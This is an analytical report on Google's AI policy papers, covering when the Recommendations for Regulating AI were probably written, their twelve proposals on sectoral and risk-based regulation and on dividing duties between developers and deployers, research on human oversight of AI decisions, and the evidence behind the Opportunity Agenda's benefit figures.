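# Google's "AI Opportunity Agenda" and "Recommendations for Regulating AI"

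## What the papers are and when they appeared

Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* (the Recommendations) and *AI Opportunity Agenda* (the Opportunity Agenda) are policy papers on how the company would like governments to regulate artificial intelligence and invest in it. The Recommendations contains twelve proposals, several of which would have regulators adapt existing laws and agencies. The Opportunity Agenda, published on 14 November 2023, covers public computing resources, worker training and wide adoption of AI. A third paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (the May 2023 Policy Agenda), links the two. In that paper, published on 19 May 2023, Google asked governments to pursue opportunity, responsibility and security together, and the Opportunity Agenda builds on that scheme.

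The May paper and the Opportunity Agenda came from Google's global affairs team, which deals with governments and was led by Kent Walker. Walker (2023) signed the post that announced the May paper, and in November he spoke for the Opportunity Agenda in an interview for Fox Business' *Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*. The Recommendations name no author, but they refer to "our CEO" and reuse passages from Google's filings to governments, so they probably came from the same team.

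Google DeepMind, the research laboratory behind the company's most capable models, is a separate unit. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it already owned, with its Brain research team. Until then, DeepMind sent its own policy comments to governments. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, asked in 2021 for advice on managing the risks of AI, Google submitted its *Request for Information* (2021) on 30 August and DeepMind submitted its own *Request for Information* (2021) in September. A year later, DeepMind again wrote to NIST separately, in *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*. Since the merger, the policy staff have drawn on the laboratory's technical work. For example, Google's June 2026 paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* links to the Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory's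 procedure for detecting dangerous abilities in its strongest models.

### The regulatory vocabulary

Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the regulators of each field. For example, a health regulator judges systems that read scans, and a banking supervisor judges systems that score loan applicants. Horizontal regulation puts AI in all fields under one law. The standard example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google called it the first horizontal proposal for AI.

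The United States tends to regulate AI by sector. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) traces this to the bottom-up way American rules develop, with lobby groups in each industry producing early versions that then pass through the legislature. Advocates of the approach argue that people who work in an industry understand it best. They may well be right, but the process has a weakness, because whoever drafts a rule first has considerable influence over its final form. General-purpose chatbots are also difficult to regulate this way, because they serve every field and no single agency is their obvious regulator.

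Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses where harm is more likely or more severe. It would regulate facial recognition used to unlock a phone more lightly than facial recognition used to monitor a crowd, even if the underlying technology is the same. Both sectoral and horizontal rules can be risk-based. The AI Act is horizontal and risk-based, so Google could praise the Commission's attention to risk and still object to a single law for all fields.

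Rules also differ in when they apply. An *ex ante* rule applies before a product reaches the public, as when a medical device needs approval, and an *ex post* rule applies after something has gone wrong, as when an injured customer sues. Google's May 2020 blog post *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* described *ex ante* assessment as judging a system by its forecast uses and not its actual ones. The description is fair, and it also contains Google's later objection that nobody can assess a use they cannot foresee.

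That objection matters most when one company (the developer) builds an AI model or system and another (the deployer) uses it for a particular purpose. For example, a firm that sells image-recognition software is a developer, and a hospital that uses it to read X-rays is a deployer. Google is often both, but its cloud business also sells AI components to many other deployers, so it has a commercial stake in how the law divides duties between developers and deployers.

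### Google's position from 2018 to 2020

Google first regulated itself, publishing its AI Principles in June 2018 after employee protests had led it to drop a Pentagon contract for interpreting drone footage, according to ETCentric's *Google’s AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws*. The Principles set out seven objectives, including social benefit, safety testing and the avoidance of unfair bias. They also list four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that contravenes international law and human rights.

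Internal committees applied the Principles to products, sometimes at a cost to the business. In 2019 a Google Cloud review committee considered products for assessing creditworthiness and concluded that, with the technology and data then available, they could produce unequal results by gender and race. The committee reaffirmed that view in 2020, and Google Cloud then paused all custom work of this kind, according to Google. The Principles therefore had some effect, but no outside body could have compelled that decision or stopped Google from reversing it.

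Google followed in January 2019 with its first general statement on what governments should do, a white paper of about thirty pages called *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation had largely worked so far and would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". An industry writes and polices its own rules under self-regulation and shares that work with the state under co-regulation. Google added that much existing law already covered AI. It said that medical regulators could deal with medical AI, product liability law applied to AI inside physical products, and equality and privacy law gave people a starting point in disputes.

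In the white paper, Google identified work for governments in five areas: explainability, fairness, safety, collaboration between humans and AI, and liability. Most of the suggestions were for guidance, such as collections of good explanations or worked examples of how to weigh competing definitions of fairness. But Google also proposed safety certification marks for critical applications and asked governments to determine where a decision should never be fully automatic. On liability, it asked them to look for weaknesses in existing rules and to consider caps and safe harbours (protections from lawsuits for companies that meet set conditions) where the fear of being sued might discourage useful products. The phrase "Not Laws" in ETCentric's headline is therefore a little too strong. MeriTalk's headline, *Google Calls for Flexible Government Regulations on AI*, is closer to the text.

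Google's historical examples fit poorly with its confidence in self-regulation. The white paper describes how the world responded to five earlier technologies. For genetic engineering, scientists agreed on voluntary limits at a meeting at Asilomar in the 1970s. The other four responses depend largely on states: the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, nuclear non-proliferation agreements, bans on PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and the Outer Space Treaty. Google drew one lesson from these examples, that international norms could prevent a race to the bottom between countries, but did not ask whether they also counted against leaving most domestic questions to industry.

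A year later, Google's public message had changed. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, visited Brussels in January 2020 to talk about AI, and in an article for the *Financial Times* he argued that AI is too important not to regulate. Google's staff have repeated the line ever since, and the version in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds "and too important not to regulate well."

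Google's filings from the same year show what it meant by regulation. In March, the US Office of Management and Budget was drafting guidance on AI for federal agencies, and Google told it that the agencies must avoid what the company called unnecessary barriers to developing and using AI. On 28 May, Google sent the European Commission 45 pages of comments on plans for rules in high-risk sectors. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones, to Regulate* (2020), the company argued that many technology-neutral laws already applied to AI, and that legislators should fill any gaps with practical rules that build on those laws.

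Google's *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI*, also from 2020, turned these comments into a short general programme. Google advised regulators to focus on applications and their results, leave basic computer science alone, and turn first to each sector's own experts and legal instruments. It also advised them to compare an AI system with what would happen without it, because refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Google wanted periodic reviews of whether rules still worked, and pilot schemes in which companies could test products under supervision. Outside regulation, it asked governments to use AI themselves, open up anonymised public data, and fund research and education. The Opportunity Agenda of 2023 develops these non-regulatory proposals, which Google had made well before ChatGPT was released.

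Between 2019 and 2020, Google changed its stated position on the principle of regulation more than the arrangements it proposed. Both papers centred on existing sectoral regulators. Even in August 2021, Google told NIST that self-regulation and co-regulation remained the most effective and practical way to deal with "a number of AI-related problems". That claim is narrower than "the vast majority of instances", and Google conceded more in the Recommendations, writing that self-regulation is vital but "not enough".

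### Dating the Recommendations

The Recommendations are undated, but they were probably written no earlier than about mid-2020. The newest dated source in their endnotes is a November 2019 study on how medical staff learn to work with AI, but their advice on what "due diligence" companies should show when no existing rule clearly covers their product matches Google's blog post of May 2020 almost word for word. Google described the Recommendations as a paper that aggregates its earlier principles, so the wording probably came from the post. The paper also names the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative launched in June 2020, as a still-emerging forum.

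The latest plausible date is harder to establish, but the paper's omissions help. The first of its twelve proposals is an argument against horizontal regulation, yet the paper never mentions the leading example, the EU's AI Act, which was proposed in April 2021. Google's policy staff knew the draft Act well. They commented on it in July 2021 and referred to it in their NIST filing that August. The paper also omits generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request, and the second half of Pichai's slogan.

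The wording also offers weak evidence that the Recommendations existed in some form by the end of August 2021. The Recommendations and the NIST filing open with nearly the same paragraph, so one must have borrowed from the other, or both from a common draft. In 2019 Google had written that AI can support decisions that are "fairer, safer and more inclusive and informed". The Recommendations keep that phrase exactly, while the NIST filing has "more fair, safe, inclusive, and informed". The simplest explanation is that the older phrase passed into the Recommendations, or a draft of them, and that someone then edited it for NIST. However, a lost common draft would explain the match equally well.

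*Recommendations for Regulating AI* is absent from Google's own records, which suggests that it did not appear early. It is not mentioned in the policy chapters of the 2021 and 2022 progress updates, but this is weak evidence because those chapters also omit the white papers of 2019 and 2020. Its absence from a page of Google's *Policy perspectives* is stronger evidence, because that page lists both white papers and dated filings up to January 2022. The list may have been incomplete. Alternatively, Google may have written the paper in 2020 or 2021 and released it only later, which would fit all the evidence.

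Google released its chatbot Bard to a limited audience in March 2023, in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT. That month, thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause in building more powerful AI systems. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, appeared on the CBS programme "60 Minutes" on Sunday, 16 April (Competition Policy International, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*). Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, described the interview as part of a public relations campaign by a worried company. When asked whether society was ready for such technology, Pichai said that institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops, but that he was hopeful because people had begun to worry early. He also said that a company should not decide the rules.

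Two reports on these remarks, Fox Business' *Google CEO touts AI as more ‘profound’ than electricity* and The Hill's *Google CEO says AI will impact ‘every product of every company’*, each mention in a sentence that Google had its own recommendations. Other articles treat the paper as new. Tech Newsday's *Google CEO warns of AI impact on every product and industry* (2023), which drew on a CNBC report, says that Google launched the document. Weights & Biases' *Googles New AI Regulation Recommendations*, a post of 17 April from a company that makes tools for AI developers, lists all twelve proposals and presents them as a response to the growing debate. It also warns that Google is a major player in the industry it wants to help regulate, and advises policymakers to hear other views. Neither Tech Newsday nor Weights & Biases gives the paper's publication date.

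The Recommendations are undated. Google probably wrote them between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and very likely before 2023. They were public by 17 April 2023. Their examples of medical devices, lending decisions and police use of facial recognition come from a debate that preceded ChatGPT, although the coverage made them look like Google's answer to it. Of the three papers, the one from May is the first that plainly belongs to the debate that followed ChatGPT. In the accompanying post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Walker rejected calls for a halt as unlikely to succeed.

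| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| January 2019 | Google publishes "Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance" |
| January 2020 | Pichai visits Brussels and calls for regulation of AI |
| 28 May 2020 | Google files its comments on the European Commission's plans |
| 2020 | Google publishes "Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI" |
| Mid-2020 to end of 2021 (probable) | Google writes the Recommendations |
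| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 16 April 2023 | "60 Minutes" interviews Pichai; within two days the press reports the Recommendations as new |
| April 2023 | Google forms Google DeepMind |
| 19 May 2023 | Google publishes the May 2023 Policy Agenda |
| 14 November 2023 | Google publishes the Opportunity Agenda |

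## Recommendations for Regulating AI: the twelve proposals

Google divides its twelve proposals into five on the general approach to regulation and seven on putting it into practice. The general ones would mostly limit how much new law governments write. The practical ones cover what companies should have to do, and include the paper's most disputable idea, that nearly all the duties should fall on deployers.

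### Existing regulators, shared standards and useful disclosure

The first proposal is sectoral regulation, which Google also recommended in its short programme of 2020. The Recommendations point out that no government regulates mathematics or biology as such, and that many supposed AI problems are really problems of complex software, which banks, insurers and retailers already use. Google wants existing agencies, which might need more resources and technical staff, to extend their reviews to AI before legislators write new laws. Where no rule clearly covers a product, regulators would publish criteria for due diligence and the company would assess itself, perhaps with further scrutiny after launch.

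The analogy with biology is weak because governments write laws that apply across fields when the same problem occurs in all of them, as with data protection. Google's remark about complex software suggests that some AI problems also occur across fields.

Google also wants rules and technical standards to work across borders. It favours voluntary standards from international bodies such as ISO and IEEE, which regulators could use as guidance or make binding by referring to them in law. It argues that experts from industry and civil society can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. However, Google expects several families of standards to emerge and asks regulators not to favour one, and having several would make it harder for countries to align their rules.

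On transparency, Google asks governments to decide the purpose of a disclosure before requiring it, because a patient and an accident investigator need different information. Publishing source code may tell most people little about why a system reached a decision, and it could help someone attack or exploit the system.

### The risk grid

Google supports risk-based regulation, provided regulators consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and count the benefits lost when AI isn't used. It recommends assessing risk on a conventional grid with five grades of severity (catastrophic, major, moderate, minor and negligible) and five of likelihood (very likely, likely, possible, unlikely and very unlikely). Google says "major/likely" could count as high risk, but so could "catastrophic/very unlikely" and "minor/very likely".

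Expected loss is the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a regulator needs to consider both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in a chemical plant's control system would cause $100 million of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If a billing system overcharges 500 customers a year by $20 each, every error is trivial, but the expected loss is also $10,000 a year. A regulator would overlook the billing system by considering only severity, or the plant by considering only likelihood.

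Google gives no formula and leaves regulators to say where medium risk becomes high. That boundary would determine much of what the law required in practice. The likelihoods are also hard to estimate for a new product with no accident record, so the person filling in the grid, who works for the deployer under Google's scheme, has a lot of freedom.

Google wants regulation to depend more on a system's purpose than on its technology or sector. It also wants safeguards to reduce the regulatory burden, so that companies have a reason to pay for them. For example, staff may be able to reverse errors easily, or a factory may put barriers between robots and workers.

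Google would exempt routine updates, such as security patches, from reassessment. It would also let companies run confidential pilots before any assessment, subject to existing sectoral rules. The exemption for pilots is riskier, because a pilot can affect people and some sectors have few rules.

### The parity principle

In its fourth proposal, the parity principle, Google asks regulators to compare an AI system with the process it would replace, and to demand more of the AI only if they can justify the difference. It argues that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's and often do not notice the flaws in existing decisions. The medical article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* also warns against double standards, and recommends comparing AI alone, humans alone and humans with AI.

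Google allows for a lower or higher standard in some cases. A less accurate system may be acceptable in a medical emergency when there are too few qualified staff. A self-driving car might need to be much safer than a human driver, because plenty of people are able and willing to drive.

A cancer screening tool shows how the principle works. All the figures below are invented.

| Patients | Cancers | Doctors miss | The tool misses |
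|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 900 | 180 (20%) | 108 (12%) |
| Subgroup | 100 | 20 (20%) | 35 (35%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 143 (14.3%) |

The tool easily passes on overall accuracy, since it misses 57 fewer cancers than the doctors. But Google adds, on fairness grounds, that better general performance "may not be sufficient" if a system does significantly worse than existing methods for certain subgroups. The tool misses 15 more cancers than the doctors in the subgroup, so it no longer passes automatically. Since Google says only "may", the decision is left to the regulator.

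Instead of approving or banning the tool outright, the regulator could have doctors keep reading the subgroup's scans and let the tool read the rest, which would reduce the total to 128 missed cancers. This only works if the clinic can tell in advance who belongs to the subgroup, for example by age. The regulator's decision could change again in a region with no doctors to read the scans, because the tool would still find 65 of the subgroup's 100 cancers.

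Google's tenth proposal, on fairness, would have companies measure results by group. They would set an acceptable range for differences between groups, test the product on a diverse set of users and consider how similar products had affected those groups in the past. Google thinks existing discrimination law is often enough, as in lending, but concedes that some unfair outcomes are not illegal discrimination and that existing laws may not have been written with them in mind.

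Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide when the tool assists doctors instead of replacing them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that two models can both be 90% accurate while one fails on the same cases as the doctors and the other catches what they miss. It proposes that each hospital compare a model's errors with its doctors' errors, case by case, before adopting the model. In the paper's hypothetical example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. The hypothetical audit finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, so the model is a weaker check on the doctors than its accuracy suggests.

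### Bricks, models and the division of duties

Google's sixth and seventh proposals make deployers of an AI system responsible for risk assessment and disclosure. Google assigns them the risk assessment because "only they know the intended context of its use". Deployers would document the assessment and show it to regulators on request, or file it confidentially with a certification body. They would also have to let people find out easily when AI plays a substantive part in a decision or when they are interacting with it directly, and describe in plain language what the system does. Business uses with little bearing on the public, such as running a wind farm, would normally be exempt.

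The only disclosure duty of a supplier of general-purpose components would be to make sure its terms of sale do not stop buyers from meeting their own obligations. Google compares this supplier to a brickmaker, who cannot predict everything that people will build with the bricks.

The comparison is right that a company selling a language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or grade essays, and that no test of the model alone would settle whether it grades fairly. But a builder who doesn't need the brickmaker to predict the building still needs to know how much weight a brick can bear, and can crush a few to check. A deployer that uses a model over the internet can test its answers but cannot inspect the model itself, so it has to rely on the developer for information about how the model was made.

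Research on AI supply chains supports this objection. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while deployers are often smaller and less technically capable. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a product that starts to produce biased answers. The deployer cannot tell whether the cause is its own system prompt (the standing instructions a company attaches to a model), instructions that another company added earlier, or a combination of the two.

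Google accepts that suppliers can provide general information about their components and guidance on safe operating limits. It has also published prototypes of "model cards", short summaries of what a model does and where it performs badly. The disagreement is therefore about whether the law should require such information. Google particularly resists compulsory disclosure of training data, citing copyright, contracts with business clients and privacy. It adds that a firm building on an open-source model cannot know where the training data came from unless the publisher has released that information. This point weakens Google's scheme, because if only the publisher knows, a duty that falls solely on the deployer cannot make the publisher disclose it.

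Defenders of placing duties on deployers reply that deployers with legal obligations will buy only from developers who give them adequate information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, checked this claim in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) by examining the terms of use of five developers, including Google. All five sold their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. The institute argued that small deployers would lack the bargaining power to change these terms. Its evidence is from before the EU's duties applied, so it shows that these developers offered little voluntarily, but not what they would offer once their customers had to comply.

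Engler (2022) makes the best case for Google's position in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, agreed that a developer cannot guarantee how its model will behave in every product, and thought the downstream company could bear full responsibility. But for high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine, he made this conditional on the developer handing over the model itself, along with documentation of the data and training, so that the customer could test it without limit. Google asks for the same division of responsibility but does not accept this condition.

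Google also relies on existing legal channels to correct deployers who misclassify their products. Those channels may be weak when harm must be traced through several companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that injured people know much less than developers about how a model works, and may struggle to prove that either the original developer or a later one was careless.

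Giving each duty to whoever can carry it out seems more sensible. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On that basis, the developer is responsible for training, testing and documentation, and the deployer for the particular use, which is roughly how the final AI Act divides them. The brickmaker argument justifies the deployer's responsibility but gives no reason to excuse the developer from its own duties.

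### Explanations and audits

In the eighth proposal, Google asks regulators to compromise on explainability and reproducibility. It argues that if every output had to be fully traceable, companies could use only simple methods such as fixed decision trees, and that no human decision-maker meets that standard. It also argues that requiring identical outputs is unrealistic, because training involves chance and some systems add random noise to protect privacy. Google suggests a statistical standard instead, under which repeated runs should give the same distribution of results.

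These are reasonable points, but Google also claims that regulators have little need to encourage either quality because the market already does. It says customers will avoid a system that behaves erratically or that they cannot broadly understand. This is plausible for consistency, which a buyer can observe, but less so for explanations, because the person who needs one is often not the customer. When a bank buys a credit model, for example, the person who wants an explanation is the rejected applicant.

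Customers may also reward explanations that are convincing but wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with cited sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the system was wrong, those who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the system did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers looked well supported. Still, the results suggest that a vendor's customers may be poor at telling good evidence from bad when the system is wrong.

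A deployer may be unable to provide good explanations even when its customers demand them. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a company that has to explain its product's predictions but cannot probe the models it bought from suppliers. It has to build its explanation from the suppliers' explanations, and the result can become less accurate with each step.

Google's ninth proposal is the process audit. Independent auditors would periodically check whether a company had set appropriate goals for its system, had the staff and procedures to meet them, and could find and correct problems. Google prefers this to stricter audits, which it says could expose trade secrets and hold back useful products. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a bad system. In the screening example, an auditor who never ran the tool on a scan could still certify that the company had a target for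 subgroup performance and a plan for testing it.

Much would therefore depend on the company's own tests. Google's eleventh proposal, on robustness, sets a fairly high standard for them. It calls for companies to test combinations of models as a whole, design systems to fail safely, and withhold a product if it poses a severe danger they can't reliably protect against. In high-risk settings, they should also keep records of inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a serious incident. But the process audit would not require an outsider to repeat any of the tests before release.

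### Human oversight

In the twelfth proposal, Google warns against relying too much on human oversight. It accepts that a person should review some outputs before anyone acts on them, such as critical but non-urgent diagnoses. But it argues that requiring review in other cases could slow the system down, expose private data to more people or introduce the reviewer's bias, and could put someone in danger by delaying an automatic safety override.

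Recent research largely supports the warning. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to, some with advice from an AI system. Those who received advice followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

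Experts also defer to bad advice in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had staged the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures do not predict error rates in a real clinic.

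Google's remedy is to train reviewers thoroughly, but this may not be enough. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors, and their accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, according to Amoei and colleagues. Changing what the reviewer sees may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians in which half the recommendations contained errors. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

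These experiments mostly concern people who fail to catch a machine's mistakes. Google also suggests that a person can make a good system worse. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors defended a strong version of this claim in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to worsen the result. They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from simulated cases. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

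The essay's case rests partly on a review of 106 experiments, whose results are more mixed than the essay's conclusion. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that they did better than people without AI in 85% of the studies. AI assistance therefore usually improves a person's work, but adding a human supervisor often does not improve the results of an AI system that already outperforms the person.

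Human reviewers can still add a good deal when they have information the system lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for some families they could consult a risk score based on past welfare records. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in those families. The researchers could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, but they estimated that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The workers also had the details of the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use, and they discussed each case as a group. Someone who sees only the AI's recommendation and the data behind it has much less to add, so a law that simply requires a human reviewer may or may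 not improve decisions.

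## The two agendas of 2023: regulation, investment and work

The Recommendations deal only with regulation. Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (the May 2023 Policy Agenda) has three parts. The responsibility part covers regulation, and the opportunity part covers research funding, copyright and worker training. The security part covers export controls, disinformation, government use of AI and safety research on advanced models.

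### A definition of high risk

The Recommendations left regulators to decide what counts as high-risk. In May, Google proposed defining a system as high-risk if it is intended for an application with a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of endangering access to essential services. This would cover a tool that diagnoses cancer but not a spam filter. A general-purpose chatbot might not qualify, even if many people ask it for medical advice, because its developer doesn't intend it for any particular application.

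High-risk systems would need documentation of their intended uses, known inappropriate uses and known risks, with advice for "independent deployers and users" on managing those risks. Only the developer is well placed to write such advice, so this duty would presumably fall on developers. It is the largest addition to the Recommendations, which put nearly all the duties on deployers and left suppliers to provide such information voluntarily.

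The other duties are vaguer. "Independent internal or external experts" would assess the risks, so a company could use its own staff. Google also proposes requiring disclosure of the results, with protection for trade secrets, but does not say whether they would go to the public or only to a regulator. Penalties would be proportionate, and companies would have a reasonable opportunity to fix a problem. That makes sense for a missing document, but it does little for someone whom a faulty system has already denied a loan, and it weakens the incentive to comply before a regulator notices.

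Google still wanted existing agencies to do most of the enforcement. It asked governments to require these agencies to publish detailed guidance on how their powers apply to AI and to report regularly on where they lack capacity. But in the security section, it also asked governments to "consider" thresholds, such as size or capability, above which a system might pose new risks and need additional oversight. Such a rule would depend on the model rather than its use. Google suggested no numbers, and developed the idea three years later in its proposal for a frontier regulator.

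Google also rejected a halt to development, arguing that it would probably fail and that anyone who tried it would lose AI's benefits and fall behind. A halt is a broader demand than the six-month pause called for in March 2023. The risk of falling behind is a good reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a pause that all the leading developers join, although someone would have to verify that they had.

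### Computing, copyright and data

*The AI Opportunity Agenda* expands the opportunity part of the May paper into proposals on infrastructure, law, work and adoption. Its main infrastructure proposal is a Global Resource for AI Research (GRAIR), through which governments would offer computing power, data and software to academics, start-ups and smaller companies. Google had proposed something similar for allied countries in May, but the November version also includes the developing world and would help countries train their own researchers.

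The public-interest case for GRAIR is strong because large models need more computing power than most universities can afford, so without public help only a few companies can study them closely. But Google sells computing power and could benefit from the project. Its model for GRAIR is an institute in Sofia, Bulgaria, which it helped launch by investing in cloud infrastructure. Google does not say who would supply or pay for the global version. Governments could limit the conflict of interest by holding open tenders or buying their own machines.

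Google asked for copyright exceptions that would let developers train models on publicly available data. It called such a copyright framework "one strong predictor" of whether a country will lead in AI, but cited no evidence. The May paper paired fair use with "choice and control" for publishers and creators. The Opportunity Agenda omits that phrase and asks for lawmaking to represent "the creators using these tools", which leaves out creators who don't use them and may have the most to lose.

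The public case for a copyright exception is reasonable, since a university or start-up cannot negotiate with millions of rights holders. Google would gain too, because it trains models on a very large scale. An exception would settle only whether training is legal, and governments could still require developers to pay.

The third request was for trade agreements that protect the movement of data across borders. Google argued that models trained on data from many countries are less biased and more useful. The same rules would also make it cheaper for Google to run one service worldwide. A government would still have to decide which data, such as health records, to keep within its borders.

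The regulatory passages of the Opportunity Agenda mostly repeat the Recommendations. Google again asks for the parity principle, for proportionate, risk-based rules focused on applications, and for technical standards that a business can follow to show compliance. One passage departs from them by saying that a risk-based approach lets regulators hold accountable whichever party, "developers, deployers, or users", is most likely to control the harm. This position is closer to Teichmann's allocation of duties than to the brickmaker argument.

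Google also warns against "siloed approaches" to regulation and against leaving a critical element of AI policy to a single agency. This can be reconciled with its preference for sectoral regulation if sectoral regulators judge particular uses while governments settle common questions, such as the use of data, across agencies. But Google then concedes that some AI problems cross sectors, which was the main weakness of its argument for sectoral regulation.

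Google illustrates the warning with data policy, where it says agencies for privacy, trade, economic growth and law enforcement may all have an interest. In practice, a privacy regulator would have to negotiate with agencies whose job is to promote growth. The result could be better-balanced rules or weaker privacy, depending on who has the final say, which Google does not specify.

### Adoption and the figures behind it

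The Opportunity Agenda recommends that governments assess where AI could improve public services, train their own technical staff and bring in private-sector experts as fellows. It also recommends scaling up promising tools, such as flood forecasting in India and Bangladesh, for which it links to Google's own product. It asks for "cloud-first" standards, under which agencies would normally rent computing services rather than buy their own equipment.

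Renting cloud services can suit a small agency that lacks the staff to maintain secure servers. It would also bring business to Google's cloud division, and an agency that builds its systems around one supplier may find it expensive to leave. Google also calls for transparent procurement rules that encourage competition, which would help if the contracts also made switching practical. For small businesses, it proposes digital coaches, grants and low-interest loans. These could help owners who have no time to test new tools, but some of the money would go to the companies that sell the tools, including Google.

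Google cites three results to show that AI already brings benefits, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best evidence is for the result on writing. Google says that writing skills improved by 71% among students who used an AI literacy tool weekly for one semester, and links to its own page on Quill, a non-profit that makes writing software. Google's charitable arm had given Quill $1.3 million towards a tool called Reading for Evidence.

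The 71% figure matches a result from a trial of a different Quill tool, Connect, which teaches students to combine short sentences into longer ones. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Effects of a Quill.org Intervention on Paragraph Revision* describes a randomised trial by College Board researchers with 82 students aged 14 or over. Quill's summary sheet, *Research & Efficacy* (2025), gives the practice period as four weeks, not a semester. The average scores on revising a paragraph were:

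| Group | Before | After | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Quill Connect | 15.08 | 25.90 | 24.93 |
| Did unrelated exercises | 19.16 | 18.74 | 19.78 |

The 71% is the rise from 15.08 to 25.90. The Quill group started about four points behind, presumably by chance, and a group with an unusually low first score tends to improve somewhat anyway. The difference between the groups afterwards is a safer measure. It was about 7 points, or 38% of the control group's score, and about 5 points after two months. According to Quill's *Research & Efficacy* web page, the researchers also found a large effect after adjusting for the initial difference.

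The practice probably improved this skill, but the trial didn't measure writing in general. The control group did exercises unrelated to combining sentences, so we can't tell from the trial whether software teaches the skill better than a teacher or a worksheet would.

Leanlab Education's *Writing Gains at Scale*, a later and much larger study, found a smaller advantage. It covers more than 100,000 students in 2,600 schools. Quill users improved by 18.3 percentage points and the comparison group by 11.5. The study used existing records and did not assign students at random, so some of the difference may come from keener students or better-organised teachers.

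Google's figure on graduation is harder to interpret. One college used an AI model to find students at risk of dropping out and gave them extra support, and the graduation rate of its seniors rose from 54% to 86%. A before-and-after comparison at a single college cannot rule out other causes. Even if the programme caused the whole increase, the support might explain most of it. To measure what the model added, the college would have had to give the same support to students whom advisers had picked without the model.

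The claim that 91% of small businesses using AI had success with it comes from an August 2023 survey by Constant Contact, which sells marketing software to small businesses. Owners judged their own success, which could mean more revenue, better customer outreach or higher productivity. The figure excludes businesses that had never tried AI, and probably also those that had tried it and given up. The survey suggests that users were satisfied, but not that other businesses would do equally well.

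In its chapter on work, Google also writes that AI "will" augment about one-third of tasks in a wide variety of occupations, and links to a 2023 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. This is a forecast, and such estimates can suggest which tasks AI might be able to do, but not whether employers will use it to help workers or to manage with fewer of them.

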